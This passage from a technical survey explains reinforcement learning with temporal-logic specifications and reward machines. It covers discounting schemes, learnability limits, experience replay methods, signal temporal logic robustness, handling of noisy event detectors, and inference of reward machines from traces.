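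The trouble is that ordinary discounting rewards frequent acceptance, while the specification only requires acceptance never to stop. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai use a scheme from earlier work that corrects for this with two discount factors. An accepting state pays r, a small positive number, and discounts what follows by 1 − r. Every other state pays 0 and discounts what follows by 1 − r². Waiting therefore costs much less than accepting. If a run accepts at every k-th step, its return V, counted from an accepting step, satisfies

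V = r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)ᵏ⁻¹ V,

which gives V ≈ 1/(1 + (k − 1)r) for small r. A run that accepts N times and then never again has a return of at most 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

| Run, counted from an accepting step | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at every third step forever | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Accepts at every eighth step forever | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.993 |
| Accepts ten times in a row, then never | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

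As r goes to zero, the return of a satisfying run approaches 1 and that of a failing run approaches 0, so the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. But at r = 0.1, the perfect corridor patrol in the second row still has a lower return than a run that fails after ten acceptances. How small r has to be depends on how long the robot needs between acceptances and how many times it can accept before it fails, both of which are unknown in an unknown environment.

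Voloshin and colleagues go a step further and do not discount at all outside accepting states. Under this "eventual discounting", the time between acceptances has no effect on the return. They prove that the best policy for the return falls short of the highest possible satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · m,

where m is the largest expected number of acceptances, over all policies, on runs that fail. If m is 10, the shortfall is at most 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999. With finitely many states and actions, m is finite, though the robot still doesn't know it. In continuous spaces it can be infinite, because some policies may complete the patrol any number of times before they fail.

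Leaving out the second discount causes a problem for algorithms that rely on the Bellman equation. In a loop without accepting states, the equation then requires only that each value equal the next, so any constant satisfies it. A discount of 1 − r² makes zero the only solution.

### Why finite experience gives no guarantee

Better rewards cannot remove the dependence on unknown properties of the environment. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. In every environment, a PAC algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best, using a number of samples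 that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

The core of the proof is a pair of environments that look almost the same. The robot starts in a state with two actions, and each action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. The two environments differ only in which action leads where. For the formula F goal, the right action succeeds with probability 1 if the robot keeps repeating it. Until the robot has seen one exit, it can only guess which action that is. To guess wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

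log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no sample size covers every environment.

The same two environments show that the rule "never enter the dead end" is also not learnable, so the theorem covers safety rules such as G ¬h. "Deliver within 20 steps" is learnable because an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step hardly matters over 20 steps. Discounted rewards are also learnable because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

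Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. With a 2020 algorithm by Bozkurt and others, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose toward 1 for every p, but the number of samples needed for a 90% chance grew steeply as p fell. An engineer cannot tell which value of p applies by looking at a trained robot.

The theorem concerns the worst environment, so a robot may well learn to patrol an ordinary building. But an engineer cannot fix an amount of training in advance that guarantees the result in every environment. Yang and colleagues list some ways around this. An engineer can get a guarantee again by knowing a lower limit on the transition probabilities or by settling for a task with a fixed horizon. Another option is an algorithm that outputs the best ε it can certify, though that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

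### Getting rewards before the first lap

A patrolling robot that explores at random may never complete a lap, and it gets no reward until it does. LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), by Voloshin and colleagues, addresses this by extending CRM's method to LDBAs. It replays each move as if it had happened in every task state. Since a jump doesn't move the robot, LCER can also store every possible jump from the robot's current position.

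LCER can rewrite single moves for Q-learning, but it has to rewrite whole trajectories for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and need the rewards that follow each action. To rewrite a trajectory, it replays the recorded movements from every possible starting state of the automaton, then adds copies with a jump at each point where the automaton allows one.

Voloshin and colleagues compared learning with and without LCER in two gridworlds, a continuous plane with coloured zones and a simple driving simulator. LCER clearly sped up learning in all but the driving simulator. They present learning curves and sample trajectories but do not report how likely the final policies are to satisfy their formulas. They call this an open problem outside finite environments.

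LCER still rewards only transitions into an accepting state. Shah's method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), also rewards partial progress toward one. Before training, a program finds all minimal paths in the automaton from the start to an accepting state and all minimal cycles between accepting states. After each trajectory, CyclER calculates how much of each path or cycle the robot completed, with a reward of 1/n for each transition on a path of length n. It then keeps the rewards from the path with the highest total and repeats the calculation after each acceptance.

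In one of Shah's examples, a robot must keep visiting red, green and yellow zones while avoiding a blue one. It has reached red and then green, but not yellow. The automaton has three minimal paths to acceptance:

| Path | Steps completed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three zones at once | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

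CyclER uses the third path. LCER could not extract any reward from this trajectory, because all three paths end with a visit to yellow. Choosing the path after the fact also keeps the designer from picking an impossible one in advance. The first two paths are impossible if the zones don't overlap, but the automaton doesn't show this.

Partial rewards bring back the risk that a robot will circle where rewards are high. CyclER therefore rewards each transition only once between visits to an accepting state, and the policy's input also includes a list of the transitions already used. Shah proves that the shaped reward still leads to an approximately optimal probability of satisfying the specification, provided there is a common limit on how late failing runs can last visit an accepting state.

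The experiments combined each patrol with an unrelated reward, such as bonuses for entering small purple regions. The robot maximised the sum of this reward and λ times the patrol reward. Shah trained each method with five random seeds and counted visits to an accepting state over an extended test run:

| | Coloured zones on a plane | Four zones, robot with lidar | Two buttons and moving obstacles |
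|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCER without the unrelated reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

On the plane, the LCER robot collected bonuses instead of patrolling. It earned 103 in unrelated reward, compared with 45 for CyclER. CyclER also neglected the patrol for bonuses when λ was too small. In a separate test on the plane, it never reached an accepting state with λ = 100 but reached one about twice per run with λ = 300.

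In the lidar and button tasks, CyclER also had the advantage of distance information that LCER lacked, because the version used there rewards getting closer to the next zone or button. Distance information alone was not enough, since two other methods that used it never reached an accepting state either. The fairest comparison is a two-zone patrol on the plane without distances or bonuses. CyclER and LCER both learned it, but CyclER learned faster and collected more reward. For F G y, CyclER without distances offers no improvement, because the path to acceptance has no intermediate steps to reward.

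### Deadlines and robustness

A fixed deadline makes a task learnable in the PAC sense, but deadlines are awkward to write in LTL. "Stay at the shelf for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms, one for each step. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, puts time limits on the operators. F_[0,4] φ means that φ holds at some time in the next four seconds, and G_[0,4] φ means that it holds throughout those four seconds. STL replaces yes-or-no propositions with inequalities μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state, such as a distance minus a limit.

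Because the inequalities have sizes, a signal can satisfy a formula narrowly or comfortably. Robustness, written ρ, measures the margin. It is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it:

- ρ(μ ≥ 0) = μ(s).
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), and ρ(φ ∨ ψ) is the larger.
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ) is the largest value of ρ(φ) in the time window, and ρ(G_[a,b] φ) is the smallest.
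- For φ U_[a,b] ψ, take each time in the window, find the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that time and the lowest ρ(φ) before it, and keep the largest result.

Suppose the corridor robot now moves continuously. Its position x is in metres, with the bench at 0, the shelf at 4 and the work area beyond 5. The formula F_[0,4](x ≥ 4) ∧ G_[0,4](x ≤ 5) requires it to reach the shelf within four seconds and to stay out of the work area in the meantime. One run, sampled every second, looks like this:

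| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| x − 4 | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| 5 − x | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The "eventually" half has robustness 0.2, the largest value in its row, and the "always" half has 0.8, the smallest in its row. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.2. If the robot had overshot to 5.3 at time 2, the halves would have had robustness 1.3 and −0.3, and the whole formula −0.3.

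Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai's preprint uses a maximum in the rule for "and", where the standard rule, given by Shah, uses a minimum. Under the preprint's rule, the overshooting robot would score 1.3 and pass even though it entered the work area. The preprint's definition of "until" also mistakenly requires the first formula where it should require the second. The robustness rewards in the experiments came from a separate software library, so these misprints may not have affected the results.

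Robustness is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the robot's history. A second robot might have positions 2.0, 2.8, 3.3, 3.6 and 2.5. Both robots are at 3.6 at time 3 and make the same final move, but the first ends with robustness 0.2 and the second with −0.4. For this formula, it would be enough to store the time, the best shelf value so far and the worst work-area value so far. Nested formulas need more memory because they can require tracking several deadlines at once. For example, if the robot must return to the bench within 30 seconds of every visit to the shelf, each visit starts a new countdown before earlier ones have necessarily ended.

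Average robustness can also hide violations. A policy that scores 1.0 on half its runs and −0.4 on the other half violates its formula half the time, yet its average of 0.3 is higher than that of a policy that always scores 0.2 and never violates the formula. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai therefore maximise the probability of satisfaction and use average robustness only for evaluation.

### A reward machine with clocks

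Their machine starts from a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states. The example formula requires the robot to reach the region between x = 3 and x = 5 eventually and, from then on, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The automaton has five states, called locations:

- *Searching* is the start and is not accepting.
- *Committed* is accepting. The robot chooses when to move here, much as it chooses a jump in an LDBA.
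- *Timer running* is not accepting. It means that the robot has left the region and must return in time.
- *Returned in time* is accepting and final.
- *Too late* is rejecting and final.

When a committed robot leaves the region, the automaton splits into two copies. One stays in *committed* to detect later departures, and the other resets its clock and goes to *timer running*. The automaton accepts only if every copy accepts.

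The reward machine keeps these copies in a memory list. Each entry contains a clock reading and a probability for each location. The probabilities come from imaginary noise in the position measurement. In the example, a robot counts as inside the region with probability 1 if it is at least 0.5 inside, 0.5 if it is on the boundary, and 0 if it is at least 0.5 outside. When the automaton splits, each copy gets half the probability. The reward at each step is r times the total probability in accepting locations.

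One row of the preprint's worked example, with r = 0.1, begins with all the probability in *committed*. After 0.6 time units the robot observes that it is at x = 3.1, just 0.1 inside the region, so it counts as inside with probability 0.6. That share stays in *committed*. The remaining 0.4 splits, half staying in *committed* and half entering a new list entry with its clock at zero:

| Entry | Clock | Location | Probability |
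|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | *Committed* | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | *Timer running* | 0.2 |

The reward is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The first clock should read 1.3, since only 1.3 time units have passed. The error is harmless because *committed* does not use its clock.

At the next two observations the robot is at 5.0 and 3.8. Although it has stayed inside the region since it committed, half of the second entry has by then passed its limit and moved to *too late*, and the machine will never again give reward for that 0.1 of probability. The scheme builds in robustness by reducing the robot's reward for staying close to the boundary, even if it never crosses it.

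### A guarantee that needs a perfect return

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai state that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of at most r per step and discounts by a factor of 1 − r after a full reward, so the return can reach 1 only if the robot receives r at every step.

The example automaton starts in *searching*, which gives no reward. The preprint's definitions include this starting state in the return, so the return cannot exceed 1 − r², or 0.99 for r = 0.1. No policy can meet the guarantee's condition, so the guarantee never applies to this automaton. The worked example instead starts counting rewards one step later, which makes a return of 1 possible, but only for a robot that commits immediately and is well inside the region from the next observation on. A robot that needs several steps to reach its goal cannot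 meet the condition under either way of counting. The preprint also allows logistic noise, under which no measurement counts as inside the region with probability 1, so a perfect return is impossible for the example formula.

Returns below 1 are hard to interpret because the machine gives partial credit when it averages over copies. For example, a rule might require a robot to come back within 30 seconds of every visit to the shelf. If the robot touches the shelf for one step, comes back late and never goes there again, half the probability ends up rejected and half stays accepting forever. As r shrinks, the return approaches one half, even though the robot has broken the rule and has zero probability of satisfying it.

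### Experiments with a 30-step deadline

The experiments used five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, the formulas concerned a single horizontal position x, rescaled so that the same limits suited every task. The easier formula required x to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder one added that after each visit to either target region, x must return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps. (The inequalities printed for this central range cannot both be true, another apparent misprint.)

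The team compared the reward machine with policies that received robustness as their reward and had a general-purpose memory. This memory was either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent neural network. They trained every method for 400,000 steps with five random seeds and the same learning algorithm.

On the easier formula, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. It beat the alternatives in every task except the one with one of the arms, where the alternatives were competitive. On the harder formula, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine reached satisfaction rates that Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai describe as optimal or near-optimal. They give only learning curves for the harder formula, not exact rates. They also smoothed the curves with a filter that keeps the highest of several neighbouring values, which makes unstable learning look better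 than it is.

A version of the machine without the imaginary noise had similar satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness, so the noise seems to widen the safety margin without raising the satisfaction rate much. It is unclear whether the success came from the memory list or the automaton's rewards, because the alternatives lacked both. Testing a policy with the memory list and robustness rewards would have separated their effects.

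The experiments also set both discount factors to 0.99 instead of 1 − r and 1 − r². This ordinary discounting led to needless risks in the two-action example, so the link between return and satisfaction probability does not hold for the trained policies. The memory list could hold 50 entries, and the machine treats any obligation that does not fit as a violation. Each step in a target region can add an entry, so a robot that lingers there can fill the list and lose reward even if it meets every deadline.

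## What engineers still design by hand, and what happens when it is wrong

In most experiments so far, an engineer wrote the specification in advance and the labels were always correct. A real robot depends on five parts that people design by hand, listed here in the order data reach them: the sensor features, the atomic propositions, the detectors, the formula or automaton, and the encoding of the task state.

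### From sensor readings to task state

Sensor features are the information the policy receives about the world. In the corridor, the only feature is a cell number. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a simulated agent the exact position and velocity, relative to itself, of twelve moving balls. On a real robot, an engineer who understands cameras and geometry has to compute such quantities from images, and they all shift if someone bumps the camera. A learned replacement would have to extract everything the robot needs for control from the raw readings and stay stable when something irrelevant changes, such as the lighting.

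Engineers need to understand the robot's task to choose the atomic propositions. Parac and colleagues require that the sequence of labels contain enough information to determine the reward and when the episode ends. If the corridor robot gets a new gripper that sometimes drops parts, the engineer has to add a proposition such as "holding a part". A system that learned the propositions instead would have to find which distinctions matter, including some that matter only for safety and have never affected a reward.

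A detector computes whether a proposition is true. For an STL proposition, an engineer chooses a function of the state and, in the form that Manganaris and colleagues use, a threshold. A detector can be trained instead, but this takes labelled data. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 training episodes for each of three simulated tasks, with correct labels from the simulator. For one task, this came to 3.7 million steps. New paint on the shelf can make a colour detector fail, and a robot with a longer arm needs a different threshold for "close enough to reach". A learned replacement would have to handle such changes and give a reliable probability with each answer.

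Engineers need training in logic to write the formula or automaton without mistakes such as ¬G h ("not always h") for G ¬h ("never h"). It does not refer to sensors, so they can keep it when they install a new camera, but they must revise it when the workplace adds a rule. A program that learns the automaton from recorded runs would have to infer even the rules that the robot never broke in those runs.

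The last part presents the task state to the policy. Engineers typically use a separate network for each state, as in QRM, or a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere. In the corridor, *collected* would be (0, 1, 0, 0). Both are easy to implement but tie the policy to one automaton. If the workplace adds a second delivery, the vector gets longer and the engineer has to retrain the network, because nothing in the vector indicates that the new states resemble the old ones. A learned encoding would have to handle unfamiliar automata and still separate any two task states that require different actions.

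### How one false label spreads

Toro Icarte and colleagues called their own assumption of perfect event detectors "unrealistic in many real world problems". They added that even if an engineer knows how often a detector fails, it is unclear what the reward machine's next state should be.

Suppose the corridor robot learned its policy with perfect labels, and its shelf detector now fires by mistake in cell 3:

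| Time | Cell | True label | Detected label | True task state | Recorded task state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | ∅ | ∅ | nothing collected | nothing collected |
| 1 | 3 | ∅ | {a} | nothing collected | collected |
| 2 | 2 | ∅ | ∅ | nothing collected | collected |
| 3 | 1 | ∅ | ∅ | nothing collected | collected |
| 4 | 0 | {b} | {b} | nothing collected | delivered |

One wrong label made the recorded task state wrong from then on, because no label takes the automaton from *collected* back to *nothing collected*. The robot drove to the bench empty-handed and recorded a delivery.

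A missed label can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the robot learned. If the detector misses the shelf, the robot is in cell 4 with the task state *nothing collected*, a combination that never occurred in training. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot still has only the initial values for this combination, so it may just as well step into the work area as turn back. With CRM, the robot has learned values for it, so it steps back to cell 3 and tries the shelf again.

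Small error rates add up over time. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false positive at each reading, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 readings is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A robot that checks the detector ten times a second takes 200 readings in 20 seconds. Keeping the chance below 1% over those readings would require a false positive rate of at most about one in 20,000. Waiting for three positive readings in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.02% if the errors were independent, but a camera that mistakes a poster for a shelf will make the same mistake three times in a row.

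### Probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels

One remedy keeps the automaton and replaces each label with probabilities. In what Parac and colleagues call a noisy labelled Markov decision process, the labelling function gives the probability of each proposition at each step. They compute it from the detector's output with Bayes' rule. If the detector fires, the probability that the event really happened is

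(sensitivity × prior) / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)].

Sensitivity is the chance that a detector fires when the event happens, specificity is the chance that it does not fire when the event does not happen, and the prior is how common the event is. In one example, two of the 108 cells in an office gridworld contain coffee machines, and the coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. When it fires, the probability of coffee is only 0.65, because most cells have no coffee, so even rare false alarms make up a large share of all alarms. In a building four times as large with the same two machines, the probability would be 0.32. An engineer who moves a robot to a new building therefore has to update the priors even if the detector works as well as before.

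The next step is to keep a probability for every task state, called a belief. To update it, the robot takes each combination of task state u and label σ, multiplies their probabilities, and adds the result to the state that the automaton would move to:

new belief in u′ = Σ P(σ) · belief in u, summed over all u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′.

In the coffee example, one firing of the detector changes the belief from near certainty of "no coffee yet" to a probability of 0.35 for "no coffee yet" and 0.65 for "has coffee". The policy receives these probabilities instead of a one-hot vector.

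A robot can make better decisions by using its belief, the probability it assigns to each task state, than by assuming the most likely state is true. For example, a corridor robot in cell 3 has a part with probability 0.65. If it goes straight to the bench, going back for a part only when it arrives without one, its expected return is 0.65 × 0.9² + 0.35 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.649. If it visits the shelf first to make sure it has a part, the return is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Going straight to the bench is better only if the probability exceeds about two thirds. A robot that rounds 0.65 up to *collected* would go straight to the bench anyway.

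False belief accumulates in states that the automaton cannot leave. Suppose the probability of h never falls below 0.01, even when the corridor robot is far from the work area. After t steps, the belief in *violated* is at least 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which passes one half after 69 steps of safe driving. In Parac's method, an episode ends once the total belief in terminal states reaches one half. When all three detectors for a coffee delivery task were noisy, a correct handcrafted machine did worse than one learned from noisy labels. Parac and colleagues explain that false belief built up more slowly in the learned machine's accepting state, so fewer episodes ended early.

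The noise levels in the experiments, 0.9 and 0.8, are the probability that an event happened given that the detector fired. For the coffee machines, the paper's formula gives 0.8 for a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. The good results at this level therefore don't show that the method can handle a detector that is wrong 20% of the time.

### Errors that repeat

The belief update treats each label as independent evidence, so it can become overconfident when labels are correlated, as Li and colleagues showed in 2024. In their Gold Mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it digs repeatedly in a cell that contains gold with probability 0.3. The update puts the probability that the robot has gold at 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which is about 0.97 for ten digs.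 The correct probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

Li and colleagues set this problem in a framework where a robot has an imperfect "abstraction model", such as a detector or a pretrained network, in place of the true labelling function. They proved that the task is equivalent to a partially observable MDP, in which the hidden state is the product state and the robot gets only observations. In principle, the abstraction model makes no difference to the best possible behaviour, because its outputs depend only on what the robot has already observed. In practice, it can make that behaviour much easier to learn. They compared three ways to use one:

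- Naive takes the most likely label at each step and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating (IBU) uses the update described above, which is also the one that Parac and colleagues later used.
- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the belief over task states directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent network.

Besides counting the same evidence twice, IBU cannot revise its estimate of what has already happened. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the corridor robot having collected its part, and then a camera shows that the robot never picked one up. The probability of *collected* should drop to zero, but IBU can only move probability along the automaton's transitions, and none leads back to *nothing collected*. Li and colleagues used a similar example to prove that IBU can be wrong in partially observable environments even with the best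 possible abstraction model. TDM can make this correction because it uses the whole history.

The experiments covered Gold Mining, two gridworlds with image observations and a simulated robot car. In Traffic Light, the robot fetches a package and brings it home past a traffic light, which it cannot see when it enters the intersection in reverse. In Kitchen, it has to make sure that three chores are done, but it cannot see which are already done until it enters the kitchen. The policies behaved as follows:

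| | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

In Kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start. IBU counts this chance again at every step, so its estimate that a given chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps outside the door, the estimate is 98%, and the robot has little reason to go in. Naive solves the task by luck. It uses the most likely label for each chore, "not done", which is often wrong but sends the robot into the kitchen to look.

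All three methods learned effective policies for the robot car, which had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as reached, and the car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. TDM performed well in all four environments, about as well as an agent with the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them.

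TDM's advantage depends on training data labelled with the correct task states for one particular machine, so a new specification requires new data. TDM may also learn little about transitions that rarely occur. Detectors for Naive and IBU can work with any machine that uses the same propositions. In Traffic Light, the language model GPT-4o, with no training on the task, worked nearly as well as a custom detector, though it only had to name the colour of a square in a simple picture.

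The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when the camera or workplace changes. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the abstraction models on data from the current policy to rule out errors from unfamiliar data. Parac and colleagues used more realistic detectors, replacing their simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. A fixed classifier repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same input. Policies with learned machines and policies with handcrafted ones both fell short of the best performance, but the classifiers also differed from the simulated sensors in other ways, so repeated mistakes may not be the only cause.

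### When no reward machine fits the labels

Wrong labels can also make the rewards impossible to explain. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, give the example of a workspace with two rows of five cells. The robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors have produced a partly wrong map:

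| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map, top row | – | coffee | – | – | – |
| True map, bottom row | – | obstacle | obstacle | office | – |
| Robot's map, top row | – | coffee, obstacle | – | office | – |
| Robot's map, bottom row | – | coffee | office, obstacle | office | – |

The robot starts at the top left, drives right to column 4, then down to the office, and receives its reward. Its map wrongly shows an obstacle on this path in column 2, so the correct reward machine predicts no reward. A different machine could work around this error by treating the label {coffee, obstacle} as coffee, because only one cell has that label.

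The two office cells cause a bigger problem. Suppose the robot reaches column 4 in the top row, drives against the wall and stays where it is. The labels are the same as on the successful run: nothing, {coffee, obstacle}, nothing, {office}, {office}, but the robot gets no reward. A reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same labels, so no machine can fit both runs, however many states it has.

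Verginis and colleagues update the map, the reward machine and the policy together. The robot stores the probability that each proposition is true in each cell and revises it with Bayes' rule after each observation. For example, a sensor might report an office with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.2 when there is none. One such report raises the probability of an office from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. The robot treats a proposition as true in a cell if its probability is at least 0.5.

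The robot keeps a working map for learning and a running map that it updates with every observation. It doesn't switch to the running map immediately, because the runs it has stored as evidence about the reward machine were labelled using the working map. When a statistical measure of the difference between the maps exceeds a threshold, the running map becomes the new working map. The robot then discards its stored runs, its current guess at the machine and all its Q-functions, and starts learning again. Until the map is good enough, the program that infers the machine may search for one that doesn't exist and propose ever larger candidates, so Verginis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of states.

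They prove that the robot eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof requires episodes that are long enough and a map that, from some point on, is more likely right than wrong. In their experiments, the method outperformed a version that never updated its map. The map stores one fact per cell, so a second dig in the same cell would not count as a new chance of gold. But the method still treats repeated observations as independent evidence, so a camera that always mistakes the top cell in column 4 for an office would make the robot increasingly certain of the error, and the proof would no longer apply. Li and colleagues also note that such methods do not scale to environments with infinitely many states.

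### Wasted time and hidden violations

Label errors differ greatly in their consequences. For a corridor robot that learned with CRM and perfect labels, they are:

| Label error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| False "at the shelf" | An empty-handed trip, recorded as a delivery |
| Missed "at the shelf" | A short delay while the robot tries again |
| False "at the bench" with a part on board | The robot stops early and records a delivery |
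| Missed "at the bench" | A short delay while the robot tries again |
| False "in the work area" | The robot abandons a safe run |
| Missed "in the work area" | A safety violation, recorded as a normal run |

The first five errors waste time or parts, and someone at the bench will soon notice a missing part. People may not notice the last error unless it injures someone. In Li's experiments, the IBU robots that kept digging or stayed outside the kitchen wasted time. In Traffic Light, the Naive robot's recorded task state never showed a violation, however often it ran a red light, because the chance that the unseen light was red was usually below one half and the most likely label was always "no violation".

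An engineer can set a lower threshold for forbidden events than for useful ones. If a 5% chance that the light is red were enough to count as a violation, reversing blindly through the intersection would count as one unless red lights were very rare. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and a robot that stops too often is of little use.

Missed violations during training also change what the robot learns. In the earlier example of the quick turn at the shelf, a penalty above about 6.6 made the careful turn optimal. If the detector misses half of the entries, and the robot drives back and delivers its part after each missed entry, the penalty has to exceed about 13.7.

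All three methods for noisy labels avoid this problem by assuming a reliable signal from another source. Li's and Verginis's robots receive the true rewards during training. Parac's robot always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, and Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. A robot that computes its rewards from its own detectors has no such signal, so it receives no penalty when they miss a violation. In the corridor, a pressure mat in cell 5 could supply the signal, provided that it does not fail under the same conditions as the camera.

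## Learning the automaton when the events are known

A robot with reliable detectors may still lack a reward machine, because nobody has worked out what the rewards depend on. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car in a residential area. The car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads, and must not stop at intersections on priority roads. After about 100 time units, it receives a reward of 1 if it has reached its destination without breaking either rule, and 0 otherwise. The car can detect when it stops and what kind of road it is on, but it has to infer the rules from the rewards.

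Xu and colleagues look for a minimal reward machine that is consistent with a set of traces, where each trace is a sequence of labels and the rewards that came with it. A machine is consistent if it produces the observed rewards from the labels in every trace, and minimal if no consistent machine has fewer states.

### Two traces that require memory

Suppose the corridor robot has made two runs. With one label per move, they are:

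| Run | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the bench | ∅, {b} | 0, 0 |
| Shelf, then bench | ∅, {a}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {b} | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

A machine with one state has a single reward for {b}, so it cannot fit both runs, but two states are enough. In the obvious solution, {b} earns a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, {a} moves the machine from the first state to the second, and ∅ leaves the state unchanged.

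Another two-state machine fits, but its state depends on whether the number of ∅ steps so far is odd or even, not on whether the robot has visited the shelf. It starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 for {b}, switches states at every ∅, and does not change state at the {a} in the second run. There is one ∅ before the bench in the first run and four in the second, so the machine gives the correct rewards in both.

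Further runs may never rule out the counting machine. Its transitions for situations that have not come up can still be chosen so that it predicts the correct reward on every run this corridor allows. The robot changes cell at every step, so whether the step count is odd or even depends on the robot's position, and a visit to the shelf changes that relationship. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function, agreeing on all label sequences that the environment permits and differing on the rest. If an engineer later adds a waiting action, the counting machine will give the delivery reward to an empty-handed robot that waits one step in cell 1.

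Some methods delete empty labels and immediate repetitions before searching for a machine, so they cannot find the counting machine. In the car example, this deletion would remove the difference between a stop of one time unit, which is correct, and a stop of two, which is a violation.

Finding a minimal machine is also computationally hard. With the corridor's four labels, there are 256 ways to fill in the transitions of a two-state machine and 4.3 billion for a four-state one. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Starting at k = 1, they write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists, and they increase k until the solver succeeds. This still does not scale to large problems,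 and they say that faster heuristics are often necessary.

### Learning a policy and a machine together

Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), a method by Xu and colleagues, alternates between learning to act and revising the machine. In the corridor, it might begin with a one-state machine that always outputs a reward of 0. The robot runs QRM with this machine, using the rewards it observes to update the Q-function for the machine's current state. The observed rewards match the machine's until the robot happens to collect the part and deliver it. The robot then receives a reward of 1, which contradicts the machine, so JIRP stores the run as a counterexample.

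The smallest machine that fits the stored run has one state and gives a reward of 1 for every {b}. JIRP keeps only counterexamples, so it has not stored the robot's earlier empty-handed arrivals at the bench, which would have ruled this machine out. The robot resets its Q-functions, uses this machine to learn to drive straight to the bench, and receives no reward. That run contradicts the machine and gives JIRP the other trace in the table, and the next machine has two states.

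Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy if it can always infer a minimal machine and the episodes are long enough. Minimality keeps the number of candidates finite because the true machine fits every trace, so the smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current candidate. A learner that could add states freely might just memorise one trace after another.

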